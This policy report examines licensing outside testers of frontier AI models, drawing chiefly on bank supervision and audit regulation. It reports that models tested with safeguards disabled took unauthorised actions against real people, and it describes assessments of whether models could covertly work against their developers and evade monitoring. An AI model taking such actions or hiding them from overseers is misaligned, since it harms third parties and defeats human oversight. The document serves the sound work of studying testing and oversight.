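# Licensing independent testers of powerful AI models: what financial regulation offers as a model

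## Pre-deployment testing and what a licence could cover

Pre-deployment testing means examining an AI model before its developer releases it to customers or, in stricter versions, before the developer's own staff use it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, do much of this testing themselves. They also let some outsiders test their models on agreed terms. In 2025 and 2026, legislators, researchers and the heads of several AI companies proposed making outside testing compulsory for the most powerful models and controlling who may do it. Several modelled their proposals on finance, where governments license and supervise banks, auditors, rating agencies and brokers. The proposals differ mainly on who would license the testers and what would keep them independent of the developers.

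### What the tests look for

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model can materially help someone cause serious harm, such as by carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon, or can cause that harm itself. To test whether a model can break into a company's computers, for example, a tester might build a small imitation of an office network, hide a file on a protected machine, give the model an ordinary employee's login and some common hacking software, and instruct it to fetch the file. After fifty attempts, the tester counts the successes and compares the model's performance with the previous model's score and the time a trained professional needs. If the new model succeeded five times and the previous model never did, that would suggest the new model offers real help to an unskilled criminal.

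A failed test is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the model may lack the skill, the tester may have given it poor tools, or the developer's safeguards may have blocked the attempt. A tester who wants to measure the model's underlying ability may therefore switch the safeguards off. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, did so in July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the institute disabled key cyber-safety filters and gave the models internet access, after which the models took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. With the safeguards on, the same test measures what a customer could get the released product to do, which is usually less than the model's underlying ability would allow.

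Many earlier evaluations treated the model as a chatbot and asked it questions as a user would, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The office-network test is harder to build because the model takes many steps on its own and the tester has to provide an environment for it to act in. Nobody can responsibly run the whole exercise for biological weapons, so testers use stand-ins. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists the outside assessments of GPT-5, which covered the feasibility of the model's plans for laboratory work, long stretches of autonomous work, deception and offensive hacking.

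### Who runs them

"Tester" is used loosely for any outside body, public, non-profit or commercial, that tests a model or assesses its developer's safeguards. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a questionnaire for AI companies, OpenAI names the testers it has worked with: the American and British government institutes, and three private organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. METR is a non-profit that measures, among other things, how long a task a model can complete unaided. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive the people who built them, and Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, is a security company. For OpenAI's o3 model, the outside testers received early checkpoints (versions saved partway through development) and the versions OpenAI was considering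 for launch.

The American government institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. CAISI and UK AISI work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements, described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The public and private testers on OpenAI's list needed the company's consent to access a model that was otherwise unavailable to outsiders, but they didn't need a licence for this work.

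### Tests, audits and assessments of safeguards

People use "audit" for several jobs that require different evidence. Suppose a developer has publicly promised that if a new model succeeds in the office-network test more than one time in ten, it will hold the model back until it has added a filter against requests for help with hacking. Testing the model means finding out how often it succeeds. Auditing the promise means finding out whether the company tested the version it released, recorded the true result and switched the filter on. Assessing the safeguard means finding out whether the filter stops a determined attacker, and whether one in ten was a sensible threshold.

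A company can pass a compliance audit with a useless filter if it promised only a filter, and can fail with a harmless model if it skipped a test. Illinois has passed a law requiring developers there to undergo annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to a survey of American rules by Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

The jobs also call for different people. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that technical evaluators understand model behaviour and methods of attack, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, internal controls and the evidence for them, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and so has an interest in this conclusion, but it holds for the example above, where someone who can break the filter may not know how to check whether the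 company altered its test records.

### Licence, registration, accreditation, supervision

A licence is legal permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. The licensor can refuse it, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. If the law required a licence to test frontier models, a company that lost its licence would have to stop testing immediately.

Registration is entry on an official list. In its weakest form, everyone who files the papers gets on the list, and the authority learns little more than who is in the market. Some registers, though, work as licences. An American accounting firm may not audit a company listed on the stock market unless it has registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which can reject an application or revoke a registration. A bill would create this second kind of register if it gave the authority the power to refuse applicants.

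Accreditation is formal recognition that a body is competent for a task, and the law need not require it. The twenty engineers could keep testing without it, though they might find it harder to persuade developers, insurers or customers to rely on their reports. Accreditation becomes a condition of entering the market only if some other rule, or a large enough buyer, requires it.

A supervisor is a public authority that continuously monitors licensed bodies and can order them to change. Without supervision, a licence shows only that a tester was competent when it applied. The tester might since have lost its best engineers or begun to take most of its income from a single developer, and no one would be required to check.

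### Developer, model or tester

A government could license AI developers as it charters banks. Just as a company needs a charter to take deposits, it would need a licence to train models above a certain capability. The government could instead license each new model before sale, as it approves drugs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favours something close to this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes his plan for a federal agency, a counterpart to the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block a model's release from its first day.

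The government could instead license the tester, as it registers auditors, and this report examines that option. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill before Congress, is relevant to it. So is a plan by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an industry-funded standards body modelled on FINRA, which polices American brokers.

A tester's licence has the least direct force of the three. It does not stop any release by itself, since a developer could still release a model that no licensed tester had seen. Preventing that would take one rule requiring a licensed tester's report and another attaching some consequence to a bad report. But a regulator that charters developers or approves models needs evidence about what the models can do. Unless its own staff produce all of that evidence, it depends on outside testers and has to decide who may be one. Licensing testers is therefore compatible with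 either of the stronger schemes, and a government could begin with it while still undecided about them.

### The executive order and the summer of 2026

As of late November 2026, Congress had adopted none of these schemes. Tam notes that bipartisan bills that included independent audits and pre-deployment evaluations were pending, and the administration relied on voluntary arrangements.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", early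 users whom the developer and government select together. This limited release may come before the public one. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House postponed a signing planned for 21 May over worries about American competitiveness, and the shorter period followed.

The order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a memorandum by the law firm Ropes & Gray, nonetheless treats the classified benchmarks and the review period as substantial measures, and as the administration's first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation.

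Ten days after the signing, the government used another route, export controls, to restrict access to AI models. On 12 June Anthropic announced that it had received a directive to suspend access by foreign nationals to its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and had disabled them for every customer (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The company shut off everyone because the ban covered foreigners inside the United States and would have covered its own foreign employees. Officials said they feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get round the safeguards against misuse (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The dispute was at least as much about whether the safeguards were adequate as about raw capability.

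In late June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and by 1 July it had relaxed the controls and Fable was available again worldwide. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities future frontier models to test before release, and said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The second intervention that summer concerned OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios reports that fear of cyberattacks drove both interventions and calls them "improvised regulation". For Anthropic, the controls had the same effect as a suspended product licence, although no statute had required the company to hold one.

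The June order called for a voluntary framework, which officials presented to the leading companies at the White House on 4 August but declined to publish. Nolan, relying on press reports and people familiar with the process, says the scheme covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define those abilities or risks. An assortment of officials, rather than a single agency, would run the review. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, appear to fall outside it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the result a "de facto licensing regime". It does not meet the definition above, because a developer may lawfully decline the review. But Thierer's complaint has some force, because after June a developer that declined had reason to wonder whether the government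 would use export controls again.

### The White House Accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, one page of voluntary commitments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the wording. Each company promises internal controls to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to stop them from hacking into other systems. It also promises that an internal team will check those controls, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess them, and an independent board committee will receive the reports. The signatories add that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Trump called the pact "morally binding",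 but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

The outside auditor must establish whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Read literally, under this clause the auditor checks them only against the company's own intentions, and could truthfully report that a weak control was working as designed.

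In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, partly to meet its commitments under the Accord (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Depending on the evaluation, the assessors can see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible.

- Apollo Research will examine whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
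- METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment.

Apollo's brief covers both a model test and an assessment of safeguards, which is more than the Accord's wording requires. Goodfire's brief is closer to consultancy. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. Desai warns about firms that help to design controls and then review them. Goodfire could end up in that position if it later had to assess models it had helped to repair.

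The other signatories also have a timetable, set on 3 December when members of the administration's AI task force met company representatives. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates from a White House statement. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee by the same day. An auditor who starts on time may therefore have no standards to check the controls against for the first month.

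Nobody licenses these auditors under the Accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor prescribes a testing method. Desai finds that it does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. The closest thing to an official check on auditors is in California, which by October 2026 had enacted laws creating a validation process for AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Because the Accord sets no qualifications, auditors without California's validation can still carry out assessments under it.

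## The argument for using financial regulation as the model

A government that wants outsiders to test frontier models could copy its rules from several industries, so choosing finance needs justification. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) bases its argument on the self-regulation of brokers, while *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* (Wills) bases its argument on the supervision of banks. Together, their arguments have six premises.

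1. An AI developer knows far more about the risks of its models than outsiders do.
2. Much of the damage from a failure falls on people other than the developer.
3. Competition punishes a developer that is careful alone.
4. The technology changes faster than written rules, so continuous supervision works better than a fixed rulebook.
5. Finance has institutions that cope with these four conditions.
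6. Governments can transfer those institutions to AI.

Premises 1 to 3 would justify some kind of regulation, but they would support drug regulation as a model just as well as bank regulation. The case for using financial regulation as the model depends on the other three premises.

### Hidden risks and other people's losses

A bank's published accounts show how much it has lent but little about which borrowers will stop paying. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, treats this opacity as one of the main reasons banks need supervisors who can see their internal records. Thomas makes the same point about AI developers, whose training methods and test results are either trade secrets or information only insiders can interpret.

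But the developer may not know much either. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that AI could cause some harms whose probability nobody can estimate and others that nobody has yet imagined. A bank that conceals a bad loan knows about the loan, but an AI developer may not have discovered that its model is good at finding software flaws. In that case, a supervisor would learn little from the company's files.

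The premise holds as a claim about access, because the developer has the model without its safeguards, the logs of its behaviour and the means to run new tests. It may also have a reason not to run them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that if a law applied only to models with known dangerous properties, developers would benefit from not looking for them. An outsider who can run tests is therefore more useful than one who can only read the developer's reports.

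Premise 2 is the standard economic reason for regulating banks. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, American authorities took extraordinary measures over one weekend to keep the panic from reaching other mid-sized banks. Trouble at an AI developer could spread too. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta 2026) gives the example of a jailbreak discovered at one company that then works on similar systems elsewhere before any company's internal review can respond. The victims of a cyberattack may also never have been customers of the company whose model helped the attacker.

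Thomas argues that the threat of lawsuits is not always enough to make developers hire good testers. They would do so voluntarily if they had to pay for all the harm they caused, but a company has little reason to fear damages beyond what it owns, because it could never pay them. Insurance would not solve this problem either. The entire pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the $750 million to $2 billion of cover on a single commercial aircraft, and the government has to insure nuclear plants above the private limit. Liability may still work well for harms that a developer can afford to pay for, which is a reason to require testing only for the most severe harms.

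### Competition at home and abroad

If one developer tests a new model for three months and its rival tests for three weeks, some of the slower developer's customers will have moved to the rival by the time it releases its model, and investors may have followed them. Thomas cites OpenAI, which shortened its testing before release, and Anthropic, which abandoned a safety commitment on new models and explained that it made little sense to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

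Anthropic's explanation is weak evidence, because blaming competitors is a convenient excuse for a company that wants to drop a promise. OpenAI's change is better evidence because it is something the company did, although the claim that competition caused it comes from Thomas.

A more serious difficulty is that a national rule removes only the pressure that domestic developers put on one another. Carpenter and Ezell expect countries with cheaper requirements to attract laboratories and computing centres. But their history of drug regulation gives some grounds for optimism. European countries long demanded less of drug makers than the United States did, before moving towards the American standard. Banking also has common standards without a world regulator. Bank supervisors from many countries agree them through the Basel Committee, and national authorities put them into effect. These precedents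 suggest that countries can converge, but convergence took decades, and AI developers may not wait that long.

### Rules that fall behind the technology

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 shows how quickly a written rule can go out of date. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and an amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill that September. In the same month, OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by spending more computation on each question, and a smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, although it outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics.

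A legislature could revise the threshold, but it would first have to decide what computation to count. For example, it would have to decide whether to include the computation developers use to generate training data with other models, and whether to count a training run twice if it fails and restarts. Each decision would give developers a new way to stay just below the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore propose regulating the firm. Their sample statute covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into general-purpose AI. They take the idea partly from finance, where a lapse in a bank's procedures can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. By contrast, what a drugmaker does after shipping a pill rarely makes that pill more dangerous. An AI developer is more like the bank, because it continues to change its models and safeguards after release. It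 can also create dangers that no test of a single model would reveal, for example by failing to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies. Under such a law, a tester would have to return regularly and examine the company's security and internal use of AI as well as its products.

Developers might try to escape the rules by splitting into smaller companies, but banking law already has tests for companies under common control, and with only five to ten American firms at the frontier, a split would be easy to notice. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to firms well below the spending line, though they say the largest developers would still need their own rules. A scheme that required licensed testers only at the largest firms would have the same gap.

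Wills proposes continuous supervision, in which a supervisor can gather information without opening a formal investigation and decide how to act on it. One who learned in March of a new way around safety filters could question every developer about it in April, without waiting for a new law.

The drawback of discretion is that companies cannot always predict how officials will use it. After the government's move against Fable and Mythos in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) noted that it was still unclear who should make such decisions or what evidence should trigger them. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) likewise found it hard to identify a coherent strategy behind the government's actions.

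Defenders of supervision can reply that the government was improvising with export controls, and that a proper supervisor would work under a statute and explain its decisions. Mehta describes how regulators decide whether banks must hold extra capital during a boom. They start from a published figure, the gap between the current ratio of lending to economic output and its long-run trend. They may depart from that figure but must address it publicly. A statute could similarly require an AI supervisor to justify its orders against published measures. Mehta also proposes court review and powers that expire unless the legislature renews them, because a government could misuse a safety regulator to punish companies it disliked.

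### The test of 2008

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 challenges premise 5, because it happened with regulators, auditors and rating agencies already in place. Authorities had run stress tests, which estimate how an institution would cope with a severe downturn, but Carpenter and Ezell note that the tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They see the same weakness in red-teaming, in which experts attack an AI model to find its flaws, because testers tend to examine only the dangers that somebody has already thought of. Rating agencies, which were paid by the sellers of mortgage securities, gave top grades to many that later collapsed. The American government then had to put large amounts of public money into the biggest banks.

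The usual defence is that governments have since repaired the faults that the crisis exposed. Tarullo reports a fair degree of agreement that inadequate and outdated rules were mainly to blame, along with the banks' own failures of risk management. That supports premise 4, since the rules had not kept up with the business. After 2008, regulators introduced or strengthened most of the institutions that Mehta wants to borrow, including higher capital requirements and "living wills", plans for winding up a failing bank in an orderly way.

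Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic failed in 2023 even though they seem to have complied with most of the rules that applied to them. Almost everyone in Washington put much of the blame on their supervisors. The weaknesses in supervision had persisted for several years under appointees of both parties. Tarullo concludes that supervision is prone to serious failure from time to time, even when the officials in charge want it to be strict. It is also easy to weaken, and he cites a Federal Reserve plan of October 2025 to cut its supervisory staff by 30%.

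*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the full article behind Wills's essay, is more favourable, arguing that supervisors often use their powers effectively despite limited accountability. The disagreement is hard to settle by counting failures, because a bank that changes course after a supervisor's warning and stays solvent seldom makes the news. Finance has institutions designed for the conditions in premises 1 to 4, and a long record of how those institutions fail. But this record gives no assurance that a licensed and supervised tester would notice the danger that mattered.

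### What does not carry over

#### Agreed measures

Bank regulation relies heavily on the capital ratio, which is the shareholders' money in a bank divided by its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. A bank with $100 million of business loans, which count in full, and $100 million of government bonds, which count as zero, has risk-weighted assets of $100 million. If shareholders have put in $10 million, the ratio is 10%, and the bank can lose a tenth of its loans before it has to draw on anyone else's money. An examiner can check most of this against the accounts.

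AI testing has no accepted counterpart to the risk measures used in finance and nuclear engineering. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that compares several industries, notes that finance has "value at risk", an estimate of how much an institution could lose over a given period, and that nuclear engineers estimate how often a reactor core would suffer damage.

Mehta tries to supply one, which he calls effective compute-at-risk:

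ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computation used to train the model, A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect. A and R are both on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with 100 units of computation, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.2 would score 10. If a second assessor put its autonomy at 1, the score would double to 20, and no accounts exist that could show which assessor was right.

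A companion measure adds up the hours that experts have spent attacking the model, giving more weight to independent experts and to those with better access. An hour with full access to the model's internals counts as 1, and an hour with only an ordinary user's access as 0.2. Mehta describes these weights as illustrative placeholders. He expects critics to say that such figures would give false assurance by imitating the look of bank regulation, and answers that they are a starting point, to be calibrated through practice exercises.

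The capital ratio is itself less reliable than it looks. Tarullo explains that regulators use capital as a substitute because nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure directly. Banks have also lowered their risk-weighted assets by choosing favourable assumptions for their internal models. The Basel Committee responded by setting a floor for a bank's own figure at 72.5% of what the standard method would give. AI measures might gain some credibility after a similar period of use and correction.

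*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* treats the lack of agreed measures as a reason to prefer flexible supervision to fixed rules. This argument is persuasive for a supervisor, who can keep asking questions when an answer looks odd. It is less helpful to an authority that licenses testers. The authority can check a tester's staff and methods, but without agreed measures it will struggle to tell whether the tester's conclusions are correct.

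AI regulators also lack a warning that bank supervisors receive from the market. When lenders and investors begin to doubt a bank, they demand a higher return for funding it. Mehta notes that nobody continually reprices an AI developer's risk in this way.

#### Rescue and recall

When a bank fails, deposit insurance can repay its customers, and a central bank can lend to other banks to stop a panic. Mehta finds no equivalent for a misaligned AI system that has begun to spread. Money also can't remedy an epidemic that someone started with a model's help.

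A developer can recall a model only if it controls every copy. Anthropic could shut off Fable and Mythos because customers used them through systems it controlled. It could not have done so if people had downloaded the models or a thief had copied them. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a failed drug usually sits on a shelf where it poses little danger, whereas an unreleased model can be stolen and used. AI testers therefore have to do much of their work earlier than bank examiners, who mostly inspect banks that are already in business. They have to test for some dangers before the developer's own employees start using the model.

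They also have less time. Lending booms build up over years, while Mehta estimates that AI capabilities change over weeks to quarters.

#### A handful of developers

FINRA has more than 3,000 brokerage firms as members, while Thomas expects an AI equivalent to have perhaps a dozen. So small a group would be easier for a public agency to supervise. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight most important bank holding companies, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*. At that rate, a government could supervise six frontier developers with 90 to 120 people.

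However, having few clients is a problem for a private tester. A tester with four clients of equal size loses a quarter of its income if one leaves, so each client has considerable influence over it. An industry body with a dozen members has the same problem, and Thomas accepts that it would need strong independent directors and a government agency willing to intervene.

Premise 6 therefore holds only in part. A government does not need a capital ratio or a central bank to let AI supervisors inspect records and question employees, or to license testers and withdraw those licences. But it cannot yet copy the parts of financial regulation that depend on an agreed numerical measure or on repairing damage afterwards.

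### Drugs, aircraft and nuclear inspection

#### Drug approval

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which testing is compulsory and the regulator can block a product based on the results. A drug company, for example, tests a new molecule on animals, then on people in three phases, and submits the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether the company may sell it. Under approval regulation, an AI tester would gather evidence on the developer's behalf for government scientists to assess. The tester's independence would matter less than in finance, as long as those scientists could see every test.

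Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for such a system exist yet in AI. A molecule stays the same after approval, but developers and users can alter an AI model by training it further or connecting it to new tools, so it is hard to say exactly what the agency has approved. Drug regulators know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and trials produce enough cases for reliable statistics. Catastrophic AI risks have no well-established indicators of this kind. Drug trials are also hard to hide, since they involve hospitals and are registered with the authorities, while a developer can test a model without telling anyone.

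Even drug regulators have trouble with enforcement. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

Carpenter and Ezell insist that approval regulation is still possible for AI. The American drug law of 1906 did not let the government block new medicines. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove that a drug works followed in 1962. Regulators might likewise learn enough from lighter rules for AI to adopt stricter ones later. Carpenter and Ezell also acknowledge that, under this gradual approach, the worst harms could arrive before regulators have learned how to prevent them.

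#### Aviation

Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares AI to aircraft, cars and drugs, and sets out his aviation-style plan in more detail. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the others. The government could block a release or reverse one. Anthropic itself would be subject to these rules.

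Under Anthropic's plan, the tester's findings would have much more influence than in most current arrangements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this plan with OpenAI's, which gives the evaluator no power to block deployment. Amodei leaves open whether the tester should be a government agency or one of several private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If the government chose private organisations, it would need a licensing system much like those in finance.

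Amodei raises two general objections to regulating a new technology: regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and the technology's effects tend to become clear only when it is too late to control them easily. He says that these objections led Anthropic to favour disclosure rules at first, but that the risks are now definite enough for compulsory testing. His plan still relies on a computing threshold, so Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism of SB 1047 would apply to it too. Amodei adds that the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and would then need stricter controls.

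#### Nuclear inspection

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, prefers a nuclear comparison. At a summit in February 2026, he said the world may need "something like an IAEA" for AI (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. In July, Altman proposed an American-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to the countries and companies that followed its rules (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). Axios describes the forum as certifying countries as well as companies.

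A tester in this system would answer to an international body and might have to inspect a developer whose own government was reluctant to cooperate. Nuclear inspectors have a basic tool for detecting missing uranium, which is to weigh it and compare the amount with a country's records. A tester could not detect a copied AI model this way, because copying leaves the original intact. The forum could, however, reach beyond a single country, which a purely American licensing scheme could not.

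Nuclear regulation within the United States is closer to bank supervision, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission permanently stations inspectors at power plants. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* still finds finance the more useful comparison, partly because financial supervisors can do almost all of their work remotely, as supervisors of an AI company probably could.

Financial regulation is the most useful model for the central question of who should judge AI developers. Auditors and rating agencies are private firms paid to judge other private firms, and regulators can take away their official status. An AI tester would be in much the same position. Aviation and drug regulation provide a clearer procedure than finance does for deciding whether to release a model.

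### Financial institutions and their proposed AI counterparts

| Financial institution | AI counterpart | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Bank supervisor | Public official with access to a developer's records, staff and models | Wills |
| Registered audit firm | Private tester that the government authorises and inspects | Amodei |
| Credit rating agency | Outside assessor that the developer chooses and pays | White House Accord |
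| FINRA | Industry-funded body with binding rules for developers | Thomas |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | New agency with the final say over that body's rules | Thomas |
| Stress test | Red-teaming | Carpenter and Ezell |
| Risk-weighted capital requirement | More testing and auditing for riskier models | Mehta |
| Extra capital during a boom | Stricter controls when capabilities advance quickly | Mehta |
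| Special rules for the most important banks | Special rules for the most important developers | Mehta |
| Compulsory disclosure by banks | Published test results, computing use and incident counts | Mehta |
| Living will | Plan for shutting down or retiring a dangerous model | Mehta |
| Central bank's technical staff | Government unit with its own AI experts | Mehta |
| Central bank as emergency lender | None | Mehta |

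## Government examiners and experts appointed by the regulator

A government can keep developers from choosing and paying their own testers by employing the testers itself. Bank supervisors employ their own examiners and keep some of them on the premises of the largest banks all year round. Anthropic used this example in October 2026 when it gave a team of outside evaluators desks in its offices. The company argued that regulators place examiners inside a large bank because the bank knows its own risks better than any outsider can. It also admitted, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't turn its examiners away.

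### How examiners supervise a large bank

The Federal Reserve (2023) described its own methods in unusual detail in *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*, published seven weeks after that bank failed. For a bank with more than $100 billion in assets, a regional Reserve Bank usually picks a lead examiner and a dedicated team. The team plans its work around the bank's risks and the problems earlier examiners found.

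Much of the examiners' work is continuous monitoring. They meet a bank's managers every week, month or quarter, and read the internal risk reports that the managers rely on. They also periodically examine a single subject in depth, such as how the bank would raise cash if many depositors left at once. They ask for plans and records, check them, interview the people responsible and send the bank a letter with their conclusions. In a "horizontal" examination, they cover the same subject at several banks, which shows them which banks have fallen behind. Examiners have a legal right to the bank's records and can question its staff under oath.

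The examiners also rate the bank under the CAMELS system, named after its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can pay out cash when customers want it) and sensitivity to market risk, such as a rise in interest rates. Each component gets a score from 1 ("strong") to 5 ("critically deficient"). The bank also gets an overall score, which the Federal Reserve notes is not an average of the six, so examiners can mark down a profitable bank because they distrust its management.

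The bank's directors and senior managers see the rating, but they may not publish it. Secrecy helps managers speak frankly and prevents a poor score from starting a run on the bank. But it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the examiners are too lenient. An AI supervisor would face a similar choice, because publishing a weakness in a model's safeguards would help anyone who wanted to exploit it.

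When examiners find a problem, they issue a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". The finding stays open until the examiners accept that the bank has fixed the problem. If the bank is too slow, the supervisor can ask it to sign a memorandum of understanding, which is a written, informal enforcement agreement. The supervisor can later impose formal orders and fines. Separate rules tie some corrective steps to the bank's capital level.

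An examiner at an AI developer could work in much the same way. Suppose she reads the weekly reports on blocked hacking requests and notices that they cover customers but not the models the company's own engineers use. She could issue a finding with a deadline, check the new monitoring herself at the deadline, and ask fellow examiners at four other developers whether those companies had the same gap.

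### What examiners found at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors, and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of the deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full, so customers had good reason to take their money out as soon as they doubted the bank. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion, and the authorities closed the bank the next day.

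Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" in his letter introducing the review. He wrote that the supervisors had also failed to act forcefully enough. They had noticed problems. The bank and its parent company had 31 open findings when they failed, triple the average for similar banks according to CCUL, a trade association of credit unions.

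The examiners were less alert to the main danger than the number of their findings suggests. Of the 31 findings in the Federal Reserve's list, more than a third concern computer security and data, six concern liquidity, and only one concerns the bank's modelling of interest-rate risk. The examiners sent that one on 15 November 2022, less than four months before the bank failed. The bank's score for sensitivity to market risk stayed at 2, "satisfactory", throughout. Its liquidity score was 1 until August 2022, when the examiners downgraded it to 2. By then, their six liquidity findings had been open for nine months.

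The supervisors' decisions over the last sixteen months show how slowly a finding could turn into action:

- On 2 November 2021, they told the parent company that its management of liquidity risk fell below their expectations.
- That autumn they considered rating its governance "deficient", but decided that they lacked enough evidence, because a previous team had rated the company satisfactory only months earlier.
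- On 31 May 2022, they issued three urgent findings, on the board, risk management and internal audit.
- On 17 August 2022, they formally gave the company the "deficient" rating for governance and lowered the bank's overall score to 3.
- On 1 December 2022, the examiners sent senior officials a memo reporting that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, and that the bank's bonds were carrying large losses.
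- On 10 March 2023, when the bank closed, the memorandum of understanding that should have followed the August rating was still a draft.

### Why the supervisors were slow

One reason was that in 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for its stricter supervision programme from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion, which delayed stricter supervision of the bank's parent by at least three years. The parent crossed the new threshold in 2021 after very rapid growth. Supervisors had chosen not to prepare it earlier, partly because policymakers at the Federal Reserve's Board worried that examiners would impose the stricter rules too soon. A new team then had to learn about a bank that was already in trouble. The team asked for 20 staff and had 15 at the end of 2022.

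An AI law with a computing or spending threshold could produce the same delay. A supervisor that waited until a developer crossed that threshold would begin studying the company just as its models became dangerous. It would do better to assign examiners while the company was approaching the threshold.

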